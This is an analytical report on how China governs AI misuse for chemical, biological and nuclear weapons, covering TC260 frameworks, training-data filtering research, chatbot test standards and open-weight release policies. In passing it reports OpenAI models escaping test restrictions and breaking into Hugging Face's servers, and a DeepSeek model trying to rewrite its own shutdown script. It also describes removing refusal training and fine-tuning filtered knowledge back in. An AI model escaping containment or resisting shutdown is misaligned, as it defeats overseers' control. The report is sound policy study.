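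The emphasis on access has grown since then. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, describes security as a "bottom-line issue" but finds that governments now give more prominence to development and practical use. Yao sees the same change in the West, with the AI summits in Paris and India moving away from safety. The Action Plan's omission of weapons may therefore reflect this wider shift in 2025 as much as anything particular to China.

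### The Party and human control

Communist Party documents carry more political authority than any of these. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals about once every five years. The plenum's decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". That clause mentions neither weapons nor loss of human control. It matters because the decision lists AI alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of national security and public safety. Listing AI with biological security does not mean that the Party thought AI could contribute to biological weapons.

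Concordia AI expected ministries to carry out the instruction but could not tell how. It cited one early sign, TC260's January 2025 draft list of future standards, and highlighted proposed standards on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks.

Senior leaders have talked about human control much more than about weapons. Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang cited the UN's success with nuclear security and biosafety at the same forum a year later, but only as a model for AI governance. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", which is almost word for word what the Initiative asked of developers in 2023.

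That month, OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, used the case to argue that loss of control was a real risk, and blamed lax American regulation. It also called for action against misuse in general, but did not mention weapons of mass destruction.

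*Qiushi* went further in November, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the challenges of global AI governance. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI improvement, systems might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay does not include nuclear, biological or chemical weapons among the dangers it describes.

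Qing Yuan describes two kinds of AI misuse, faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities during 2026, and blames "lawbreakers" for both without mentioning terrorists. Qing Yuan also fears that a military algorithm's misjudgement could escalate a conflict. On access to AI, the essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital.

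*Qiushi* repeated the passage on human survival unchanged eleven days later in a shorter version for its website, so its inclusion was deliberate. It is harder to judge how far the passage represents the leadership's view. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But it may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay contains no call to slow down.

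Preventing weapons misuse therefore has less political backing in China than preventing loss of control. Xi has spoken publicly about keeping AI under human control, and the Party's main journal has published on the subject, while the detailed warning about weapons comes from a technical committee. An official who wanted binding rules on weapons knowledge could cite the Third Plenum's general call for oversight, but would find little specific support for such rules in these texts.

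### How Chinese security scholars judge the risk

Academics have been much more explicit. The fullest discussion is the March 2026 collection of six essays on non-state actors from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It is scholarship, not state policy, though CISS also does commissioned research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. Two of the essays first appeared on the website of the Brookings Institution in Washington, so they were partly meant for American readers.

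Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is the most alarmed. He writes that AI could help groups to develop, move and deploy nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction cheaply and secretly, and could make bioterrorism easier. He adds that a group might tamper with the AI in a state's nuclear command system to blackmail the government. His essay doesn't estimate how likely these scenarios are or discuss the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material.

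Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, is more measured about likelihood. She describes an international consensus that AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation are the near-term risks, while CBRN misuse is improbable but would have extremely severe consequences. She thinks the danger is that AI condenses expert knowledge and gathers scattered information, not that it will give a group a new weapon overnight. She relies on a report by the American research organisation RAND, which found that three models from 2024 could give fairly accurate technical guidance on work with a dangerous virus. Like the written uplift trials, the report does not show whether a novice could carry out the work.

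Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, studied how terrorists have used language models. He found their use "scattered and experimental" and saw no fundamental change in terrorism so far. Most of his real cases involve propaganda, recruitment or planning. One is a video with an AI-generated newsreader that Islamic State supporters shared after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. He expects AI to make chemical and biological knowledge easier to obtain, but cites no case of a group using it to make a chemical or biological weapon.

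Qi Haotian of Peking University warns against alarmism. He argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratory oversight is weak, materials can cross borders and practical know-how is circulating online. If he is right, a government could considerably reduce the risk by inspecting laboratories and controlling materials, without placing controls on the models. His argument is persuasive for today's systems, but it depends on practical know-how remaining scarce, and better models could supply more of it.

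The scholars also disagree with one another about remedies, and sometimes with their government's diplomacy. Sun wants multilateral export controls to cover highly capable models, and cloud companies to check who is training models on their machines. He concedes that the American controls mainly serve competition, but thinks they also help keep such models from unidentified users. His view differs sharply from the official complaints about technological barriers. Xiao would let developers release general reasoning and programming abilities openly, but restrict any model with proven CBRN capabilities. Lu proposes a binding convention with minimum safety reviews for open-source models, patterned on the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

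Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, doubts that nuclear controls are a good model for AI. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by guarding materials and holding each state responsible for the companies and laboratories on its territory. AI is commercial, easy to copy and already widespread, so he would restrict its most dangerous uses rather than the technology itself. Qi suggests that China and the United States start by adopting basic safeguards on chemical and biological outputs in parallel, which would not require a treaty.

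Some leading Chinese computer scientists think there is less time for this than the security scholars imply, at least for cyberattacks. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, reports their warning that non-state groups with limited skills could have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The notice gives no timeframe for biological weapons.

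## Keeping weapons knowledge out of training data

A developer can make a model less useful to a weapon maker by leaving the relevant knowledge out of its training data. TC260 first recommended this in September 2024, in clause 4.1.2(c) of Framework 1.0. The clause asks developers to select training data strictly and "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" from fields where the risk is high. It gives missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as examples.

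The clause is very short. TC260 did not repeat it in the framework's ten guidelines for developers, although only developers can carry it out. The guidelines do recommend sampling and testing training data, but in a passage about bias.

### Secrets or hazards?

Framework 1.0 ends with a table that matches each risk to its countermeasures. The table lists the exclusion clause as a countermeasure to two data risks, improper or poisoned training content and data leakage. It does not list the clause for the misuse of dual-use technology, the entry that contains the weapons warning. The only countermeasures given for that risk are the measures on limiting what a system can do and tracing what people use it for.

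One possible explanation is that "sensitive data" meant secrets. A model trained on a missile institute's internal documents might repeat them to a user, which would be a leak regardless of the user's intentions. On this reading, a developer has to exclude only material that should never have been in a public dataset. Alternatively, the clause may cover all hazardous knowledge, including what is published in scientific journals, and the table may be imprecise.

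The table is certainly rough. It lists five of the six data clauses against improper content, including one on moving data across borders. The filtering clause also names exactly the same weapons as the misuse warning, which would be an odd coincidence if TC260 saw no connection. The broader reading therefore seems more likely, but a company that looked up the weapons risk in the table would not find filtering listed.

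Framework 2.0 repeats the clause almost word for word. Sheehan and Singer present it as one of the countermeasures to terrorists' use of weapons knowledge, which supports the broader reading. They also argue that TC260 accepted in Framework 2.0 that training inevitably picks up some dual-use knowledge. If they are right, "ensure exclusion" requires more than the committee thought achievable, and developers can only aim to exclude the most dangerous knowledge.

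TC260 may have changed the clause again in Framework 3.0, since the notice carried by Xinhua mentions adjustments to the technical countermeasures. None of the seven data risks on the current list mentions weapons. "Improper" training content now mainly means false or biased content, which can lead a model to produce illegal output.

In one of the seven entries, however, TC260 warns that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data stay hidden in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They can come out later if the protections are weak, if the model has not "forgotten" them, or if a user draws them out. The entry concerns leaks of data and personal information, but weapons knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model for the same reason. This is the main argument for filtering the data before training.

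### What counts as sensitive, and how to find it

To build a filter, a developer must decide what it should catch. Framework 1.0 names fields but does not define "sensitive". A narrow definition would cover only explicit instructions for making a weapon, which are a small part of the problem. A broad one might cover laboratory methods for growing and altering viruses, and a model trained without them would be less useful to people who develop vaccines. Chemistry has the same difficulty because the science behind pesticides overlaps with that behind nerve agents.

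Without a detailed list of the most dangerous knowledge, two companies can both say they follow the clause while removing very different amounts of text. A public list would help people who want to misuse it, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the clause vague, but a regulator could give the list to developers in confidence.

The developer then has to find the material in a collection of training text too large for people to read. Keyword searches are fast but imprecise, because the name of a disease appears in veterinary manuals and news reports as well as in weapons research. A classifier, a smaller AI model trained to score documents, takes context into account but needs more computing power. Developers can combine the two by using keywords to find suspicious documents and running the classifier only on those.

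Chinese standards are much more exact about this step, although they apply it to other kinds of content. GB/T 45654-2025, the voluntary standard on generative AI services that CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* gives in English, sets numerical limits at several points:

- Before collecting data from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5 per cent is illegal or harmful information, the developer should not collect from that source.
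- After collection, the developer checks the data again, and should not train on a source that exceeds the same 5 per cent limit.
- Human reviewers then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, of which at least 96 per cent must pass.
- Software using keywords and classifiers checks at least another 10 per cent of the corpus, with a pass rate of at least 98 per cent.

An item passes if it shows none of the 31 risks in the standard's annex, which include subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. The list does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The closest risks are promoting terrorism and endangering national security, but a paper on how to culture a dangerous virus does neither.

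Adding weapons to the annex would not be enough, because random sampling is better at catching common problems than rare ones. If one document in 10,000 contained knowledge that would really help a weapon maker, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Even if the reviewers found a few, the corpus would still pass, because a 96 per cent pass rate allows 160 failures. That many failures may be tolerable for insults or pornography, where a small remainder does limited harm. To keep out weapons knowledge, a developer would need to scan the entire corpus and accept far fewer misses.

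A companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day, 1 November 2025. It sets separate requirements for collecting, preprocessing and using pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. It also has a chapter on the smaller datasets that developers use later to adjust a model's behaviour. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of the earlier draft, Georgetown's CSET noted that it had not yet seen a public full text of the final version.

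### Removal, retraining and checking

Once a filter has flagged something, the developer can discard the whole document or only the dangerous passage. GB/T 45654 applies its 5 per cent limit to whole sources, so a website is excluded entirely if it exceeds the limit and can stay if it falls below. This works poorly for weapons knowledge because much of it comes from respectable sources. A microbiology journal might contain three worrying papers among thousands of valuable ones, and a sensible developer would not discard the whole journal to remove them.

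Removing text from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to train a new one, and a full training run for a leading model is so expensive that few companies would repeat it to correct one mistake. In practice, developers must choose before training whether to filter, without knowing how capable the model will be. Framework 1.0 does not specify whether a developer that discovers dangerous material in the corpus after training should retrain, try to remove the knowledge from the model, or rely on other safeguards.

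The last step is to check how much weapons knowledge remains in the new model. The best method is to train a second model on the unfiltered corpus and ask both the same questions, which shows how much of that knowledge the filter removed and how much it weakened the model in other areas. Framework 1.0 recommends regular safety tests but does not connect any of them to the exclusion clause. The tests of answers in GB/T 45654 do not show whether the knowledge was removed, because a model can refuse a question about weapons and still contain knowledge that someone could obtain by getting past the refusal.

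Europe's approach gives developers similar freedom. METR, an American AI evaluation group, based its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU's code of practice. The template includes training-data filtering among the safety measures a developer might use.

### How much filtering removes

Researchers have only recently begun to measure the effects of filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about CBRN weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

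The 33 per cent is the reduction in the model's margin above random guessing, which would get about 25 per cent of the questions right. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8, a difference of about three points. Because the unfiltered model was not far above chance, the experiment shows that filtering works in principle but gives little indication of how much it would remove from a model that already outscores virologists.

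In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger result by concentrating on biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without filtering the data. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then judged them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

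The researchers then tried to teach the models the filtered material through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Models with safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. A determined group could continue fine-tuning for longer, but it would first need to collect the right text, and a group able to do that has less need of the model.

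This result matters especially for China because many of its leading models have open weights. Users can download these models and remove their safeguards, but they would still need another source for any weapons knowledge left out of the training data.

The main doubt is whether filtering would work on larger models, which might work out missing facts from related ones. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is far smaller than the ones leading companies release. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, found some evidence against this worry. Using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, they trained models of up to about 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of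 the computing power. Removing individual tokens also did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents.

However, even the largest model tested was small by current standards. Medicine is also a very large subject with a recognisable vocabulary, which makes it easier to filter than a few dangerous methods scattered through ordinary biology papers.

OpenAI filtered the training data for a much larger open-weight model, gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. The larger version has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI reused the CBRN filter it had built for GPT-4o. Its researchers then fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it a web browser. The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI's o3 and at most slightly better than other open-weight models, including Chinese ones. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered version, so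 it is unclear how much of this was due to the filter.

If one company filters weapons knowledge out of its training data and a competitor releases an equally capable open model without doing so, anyone looking for that knowledge can download the competitor's model. Filtering protects the public much better when every leading developer does it, which is a reason to include it in a common standard. China has the institutions to write one, though it would not cover American or European models.

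### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest Chinese example of filtering involves hacking. Moonshot, a Beijing company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

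Moonshot gave up some performance for safety despite a competitive market. The model failed 19 per cent of tasks, up from 9.5 per cent. It was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so users can now try to train the missing skills back in.

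The effect was probably modest because hacking draws heavily on programming and logical reasoning, which Moonshot wanted its model to have. A model that is good at both can work out a lot about attacking software without having read about attacks. Biology depends more on particular facts from experiments, which are harder to derive by reasoning, so a filter might remove a larger share of dangerous ability there. The results of O'Brien and colleagues also suggest this, although they used much smaller models and a different kind of test.

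Moonshot is not known to have taken a similar step for biology or chemistry. The exclusion clause does not name the field that Moonshot filtered, and there is no comparable figure for the fields it does name. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a description of its training methods, which lists hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringements as content that its filters remove. The description does not mention weapons. DeepSeek may do more than it discloses, but its list resembles the annex of GB/T 45654, as one would expect if companies filter for what officials check.

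Commercial priorities could also explain the difference. Companies that deploy AI agents already worry about cyberattacks, and developers can quickly measure a model's hacking skill on a computer. Biological risk is harder to measure, and customers are not asking developers to reduce it.

### Looking up what the model never learned

Filtering is also limited because the exclusion clause affects only what a model learns in training. As TC260's own warning about retrieval tools in Framework 2.0 implies, a model with such tools can still look up the excluded information.

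O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this weakness. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the text they were given, for example through a search tool. The filter held up well against fine-tuning but was therefore much less useful against someone who had the right documents.

How serious this is depends partly on who runs the system. A company with its own chatbot can screen the pages its search tool returns, using the same definition of sensitive material as for its training data. Framework 1.0's clause does not cover this screening, because it applies only to training data. With a downloaded model, the user, not the developer, chooses the documents and the search tool.

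Retrieval does not restore everything, though, because the documents have to be accessible and someone has to recognise the right ones. A beginner may not know what to search for, and a model without the background knowledge may be worse at telling a sound method from a useless one. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice more than a trained scientist, who can supply the documents and judge the answer. It would also be more effective against knowledge scattered over hundreds of papers than against a single complete set of instructions.

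TC260 has since paid more attention to retrieval. In its 2026 list of data risks, it warns that attackers may make a deployed system's answers less accurate by tampering with the knowledge bases, document libraries and web pages the system consults. For weapons misuse, however, the danger is that the system will retrieve accurate documents. Agents increase this danger because they can search repeatedly and combine what they find without waiting for the user's next question.

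## Limiting functions, testing answers and tracing users

Filtering leaves some weapons knowledge in a model, and search tools can supply more, so the company that runs the system has to control how people use it. TC260 proposed in clause 4.2.2 of Framework 1.0 that providers limit a service to its customers' actual needs and "cut AI systems' features that might be abused". It also proposed that they get better at tracing "the end use of AI systems", to prevent uses such as making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

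Cutting features is easiest in a product with a narrow purpose. A bank's customer-service assistant does not need to discuss chemistry, and the clause bars services outside a system's preset scope. A general chatbot has no such scope, since people use it for many tasks, including chemistry homework. The provider could still withhold tools, such as a connection to laboratory equipment, but TC260 did not name any features to cut.

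"End use" is another term from export control. An exporter of specialised equipment asks the buyer who will use it and for what, and can refuse the sale if the answer is unconvincing. A chatbot provider may have millions of users and sees only their conversations, so it can't tell whether someone used an answer to study for an exam or to poison someone. In practice, tracing end use would mean recording who asked what and looking for worrying patterns. TC260 did not specify which patterns to look for or whom the provider should tell.

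In the next clause, on a different risk, TC260 asks for strict measures against the abuse of systems that analyse "users' inquiries to profile their identity, preference, and personal mindset". This makes tracing more awkward, because a provider searching its records for potential weapon makers would be doing something quite similar.

Framework 2.0 probably kept both measures, since it kept the clause on training data almost word for word, though Sheehan and Singer cite only the data clause when they describe its response to weapons misuse. In the principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to guard against abuse. According to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the framework also promotes traceability, so that companies can detect, locate and deal with problems. This is broader than tracing end use, because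 it would cover faulty agents as well as malicious users.

Limiting an agent's functions mostly means withholding permissions and tools. In May 2026, the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on agents, which ask developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. The guidelines also say that users should keep the final decision, which helps when an agent does something its user did not want but does little to stop a user who wants its help with a weapon.

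### Filing, keyword lists and question banks

The binding rules on chatbots are older and much more practical than the frameworks. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost every general chatbot.

The company files with the provincial office of the CAC before launch. It submits its safety self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials access to the model so that they can test it. A company that builds an app on another firm's filed model goes through a shorter registration.

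GB/T 45654-2025, the voluntary standard behind the self-assessment, sets numerical targets for the keyword list and the tests. They largely carry over from TC260's technical document of February 2024:

- The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. They cover 17 of the standard's 31 content risks, eight of them mainly political or violent and nine to do with discrimination.
- The main question bank should have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The company draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
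- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on the same 17 risks as the keyword list. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more.
- A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of the same size.

The third bank is meant to stop a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The bank's questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, and personal characteristics such as gender and health.

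The 31 risks are the same ones that companies use to check training data, and none mentions nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A catch-all entry for other content that Chinese law prohibits would very likely cover instructions for making a chemical weapon. But a company can fill that entry's share of the question bank with questions about gambling or fraud, and so meet every target in the standard without asking its model any questions about weapons.

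Adding weapons questions would help, but the pass marks would still be too low. A model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous questions answers one in twenty. If each rewording had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting an answer, a user would be more likely than not to get one within 14 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an answer may be wrong or useless.

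Testing after launch is weaker than testing before it. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that assessment under Framework 3.0 combines companies' own tests with third-party checks and official spot checks. In the same report, carried by China National Radio, Wang Zhiwei said that regular professional testing was still lacking for safety guardrails, the filters and other controls that a company places around a model. Wang is from the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped prepare the framework.

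### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

The tests in GB/T 45654 check whether a chatbot produces content it should not. The tester asks a question and judges the answer, and a refusal counts as a success. This is a sensible way to check a public product because it also tests any filters the company has added.

A test of dangerous ability measures how much the model could help someone if its safeguards failed. A refusal is almost no evidence of what the model can do, so testers try to get its best performance. They may use a version without refusal training, give it search tools and set it problems that require expertise. They then compare its score with the scores of scientists or of people working without AI. Unlike in the content test, a high score is a bad result.

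The two kinds of test can easily give opposite results for the same model. A model with expert knowledge of viruses could pass the standard's content test by refusing every forbidden question, while a weak model that knows no virology might fail it by repeating ethnic stereotypes. The first model would be much more dangerous than the second if someone removed its safeguards.

Chinese researchers test models for dangerous abilities, though no filing rule requires it. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. Its analysis covers where a system runs, who might pose the threat and which abilities would enable the harm. A question bank covers none of these, since it tests answers without regard to who is asking or what they could do next.

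### Real names

China has an unusually strong basis for tracing users because people there rarely use large online services anonymously. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, have required providers to verify users' identities by mobile number, identity document or similar means, and to block unverified users from publishing content. Chinese mobile numbers are registered to named people. An early draft of the Interim Measures would have required real identities for generative AI services in general, but the final version omitted this requirement.

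Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that officials are confident of their control over the domestic internet partly because of these layers of identity checks. He is writing about political dissent, but the checks would also help police find someone who had asked a chatbot about weapons. They are less useful for noticing that person in the first place, because a verified name does not show intent and a determined attacker can borrow a phone or use a foreign service.

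The Interim Measures forbid providers from illegally keeping inputs and usage records that identify a user. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these are technical records and need not contain conversations. It is unclear how long a provider should keep a suspicious conversation, although TC260's idea of tracing end use depends on this.

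### A suspicious question to a hosted chatbot

A user who asks a Chinese chatbot how to make a common industrial chemical more poisonous could be a safety engineer, a novelist or someone planning an attack.

By the time a user asks a question, the company has filed its model and has probably linked the user's account to a phone number. The company screens the question with keywords and classifiers. A question that names a well-known chemical weapon may well trigger the filter, because many companies would put such names on their keyword lists without being told to. A question that mentions only an ordinary industrial chemical probably won't, because blocking those words would make the chatbot useless to farmers and cleaners.

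Under Chinese standards, the model should refuse a question that is plainly meant to obtain illegal content. This question is ambiguous, and neither refusal bank has to include anything similar, so whether the model answers depends on the company's own policy. The company could pass the tests with a model that refused all questions about toxic chemicals, or with one that answered nearly all of them.

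Western companies have more specific written policies for this situation. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) has a basic policy of declining requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. It adds "heightened safeguards" for prompts that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, and it names CBRN weapons as a concern. The chemistry question shows no clear intent, so it would probably get past the basic policy, but the additional safeguards might catch it. Their success would depend on how well xAI's filters detect risk, which cannot be determined from the policy alone.

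The Interim Measures require a Chinese company that notices its chatbot has given a harmful answer to stop generating the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. If the company finds that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the user, restrict functions or suspend service. It must also keep the records and report the case. TC260's 2024 document recommended suspending service after a user entered three illegal inputs in a row or five in a day.

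A single ambiguous question meets none of these conditions. The Measures do not specify how much suspicion justifies a report, and they don't require anyone with knowledge of chemistry to review the conversation. If the user divides the question among three chatbots, each company sees only a harmless part, and neither the Measures nor GB/T 45654 provides a way for the companies to share information. If the user then buys chemicals, separate controls on dangerous substances may apply, but the seller doesn't know about the conversation and the provider can't trace the end use, however good its records are.

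### The same question to a downloaded model

If a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, most of these protections no longer apply, because the developer cannot check the user's account, screen their questions or keep records. The model may still refuse, because refusal training changes the weights. But the user can try to remove that training, and the developer cannot repair a copy already downloaded.

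The Interim Measures do not apply to people who use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They also appear not to cover a developer that only publishes weights, though most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot, which they must file. A company that hosts someone else's open model for the Chinese public becomes a provider, with all the usual duties. The 2024 technical document told companies building on another firm's foundation model to use a filed one. A host in another country has no such obligation.

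The cost of hardware is a partial safeguard. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth to run at full capacity. A small group would probably choose a smaller model or rent computing power, and the rental company would know who was paying, though usually not what the customer asked the model. This safeguard weakens as smaller models improve. According to Geopolitechs, lightweight open-source models that lower the barriers to entry were among the developments that led TC260 to revise its framework in 2025.

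Framework 1.0 addressed open models only indirectly, with a warning that security flaws in a foundation model pass to systems built on it. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 contained China's first authoritative discussion of risks from open weights. TC260 warned there that defects in an open model could spread and grow as others adapted it, and that open foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

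Inherited flaws and malicious models need different remedies. Inherited flaws are accidental, and the companies that build on a flawed model usually want to fix them, whereas someone who deliberately alters a model to do harm will ignore advice. TC260 proposed only that developers better assess how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. This could help with inherited flaws but would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from retraining a model. Sheehan and Singer call the proposal unsatisfying but credit TC260 for acknowledging the risk at all.

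In Framework 3.0, TC260 turned to people who download and use open-source models, and set out what they are prohibited from doing. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview that also describes stronger management of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain. The interviewer called the prohibited acts red lines, but neither the interviewer nor the guest, the law professor Wen Yuheng, listed them. Wen described a "dynamic balance" in which safety requirements rise and fall with the level of risk.

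Putting prohibitions on the user makes some sense, since only the user controls a downloaded copy. The prohibitions could guide companies and universities that want to stay on good terms with regulators. But Framework 3.0 is not binding, so an act it prohibits is illegal only if a law forbids it. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon is already breaking far more serious laws, and a user abroad has little reason to read the framework. Outside scrutiny may achieve more. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage independent evaluators and security researchers testing and auditing open models, which could reveal a dangerous ability before many people have exploited it.

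### The case for open weights

Chinese developers have substantial reasons to keep publishing their models. DeepSeek restated its own in a risk policy of 3 December 2026, which 程 (2026) summarises in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and let organisations run the model themselves and keep their data under local control. It also argues that open models add defences that users can adapt, so that society depends less on any single closed system.

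Some evidence from cybersecurity supports the argument about defence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work, according to The Straits Times. The argument is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days, but developing a vaccine or an antidote takes far longer, and an open model gives the defender no comparable advantage.

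Developers less often mention the commercial and political reasons for releasing models openly. Webster notes that open releases attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, which lack the chips to serve large numbers of users themselves. Open releases also spread Chinese technology abroad and undercut expensive American products. In a July 2026 speech, Xi publicly encouraged open source but also called for security and controllability. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness with these goals.

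He thinks that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a dangerous biological or chemical agent could change officials' minds. Their options would then include banning open releases, filtering training data and strengthening refusals. Officials may also believe they have time, because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones and any new danger should appear in the United States first. That reasoning is risky for open-weight models, because a Chinese developer may publish one with the same ability before the warning comes, and the government could not recall it.

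### DeepSeek's release rules

DeepSeek's December policy is the most detailed Chinese attempt so far to decide which models are safe to publish. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosted services and open weights now need separate approvals, so a model approved for DeepSeek's own website will not automatically be released for download.

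The separation exists because the company's server-side guardrails do not come with the weights. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the guardrails and 12 per cent with them. That result concerns loss of control, and the gap could be larger or smaller for questions about weapons.

DeepSeek compares each new model with others, separately for each risk. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in a given area is in tier L1, and DeepSeek may publish it. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but is still behind the frontier is in L2. For these models, DeepSeek analyses whether the model comes close to a "red line", gives priority to safeguards that continue to work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. The company's ethics committee of at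 least seven members must approve. A model that reaches the frontier is in L3, and DeepSeek will not publish its weights unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

Comparing a model with existing ones is reasonable, because if an equally capable model is already available, publishing another adds little for a would-be attacker. But the standard becomes looser whenever any developer publishes something more dangerous. A model could then qualify for L1 while giving serious help with a biological weapon, because another open model gives more. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but it is uncertain how much weight the cumulative figure carries in an L1 decision.

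The policy is also DeepSeek's own, and no regulator has to approve the tier the company chooses. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

### What Western developers have done

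Western developers of open-weight models have faced the same problem and have not agreed on an answer. Like Chinese developers, Meta presents openness as a national advantage. Its *Our Open Source Approach* (2025) says that open-source AI "levels the playing field" by giving people free access to expensive technology, and calls open release essential to American leadership in innovation, the economy and national security. In a separate framework published the same month, Meta said it would not release a model that it judged to pose a high risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons.

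xAI's approach shows how badly a policy for hosted models can fit open ones. Its framework says that it will "train and instruct" its models to refuse. The effects of training stay in the weights unless someone removes them, but instructions that the company adds to each conversation, and filters on its servers, do not reach a person who runs the model at home. xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, in the same month as the framework.

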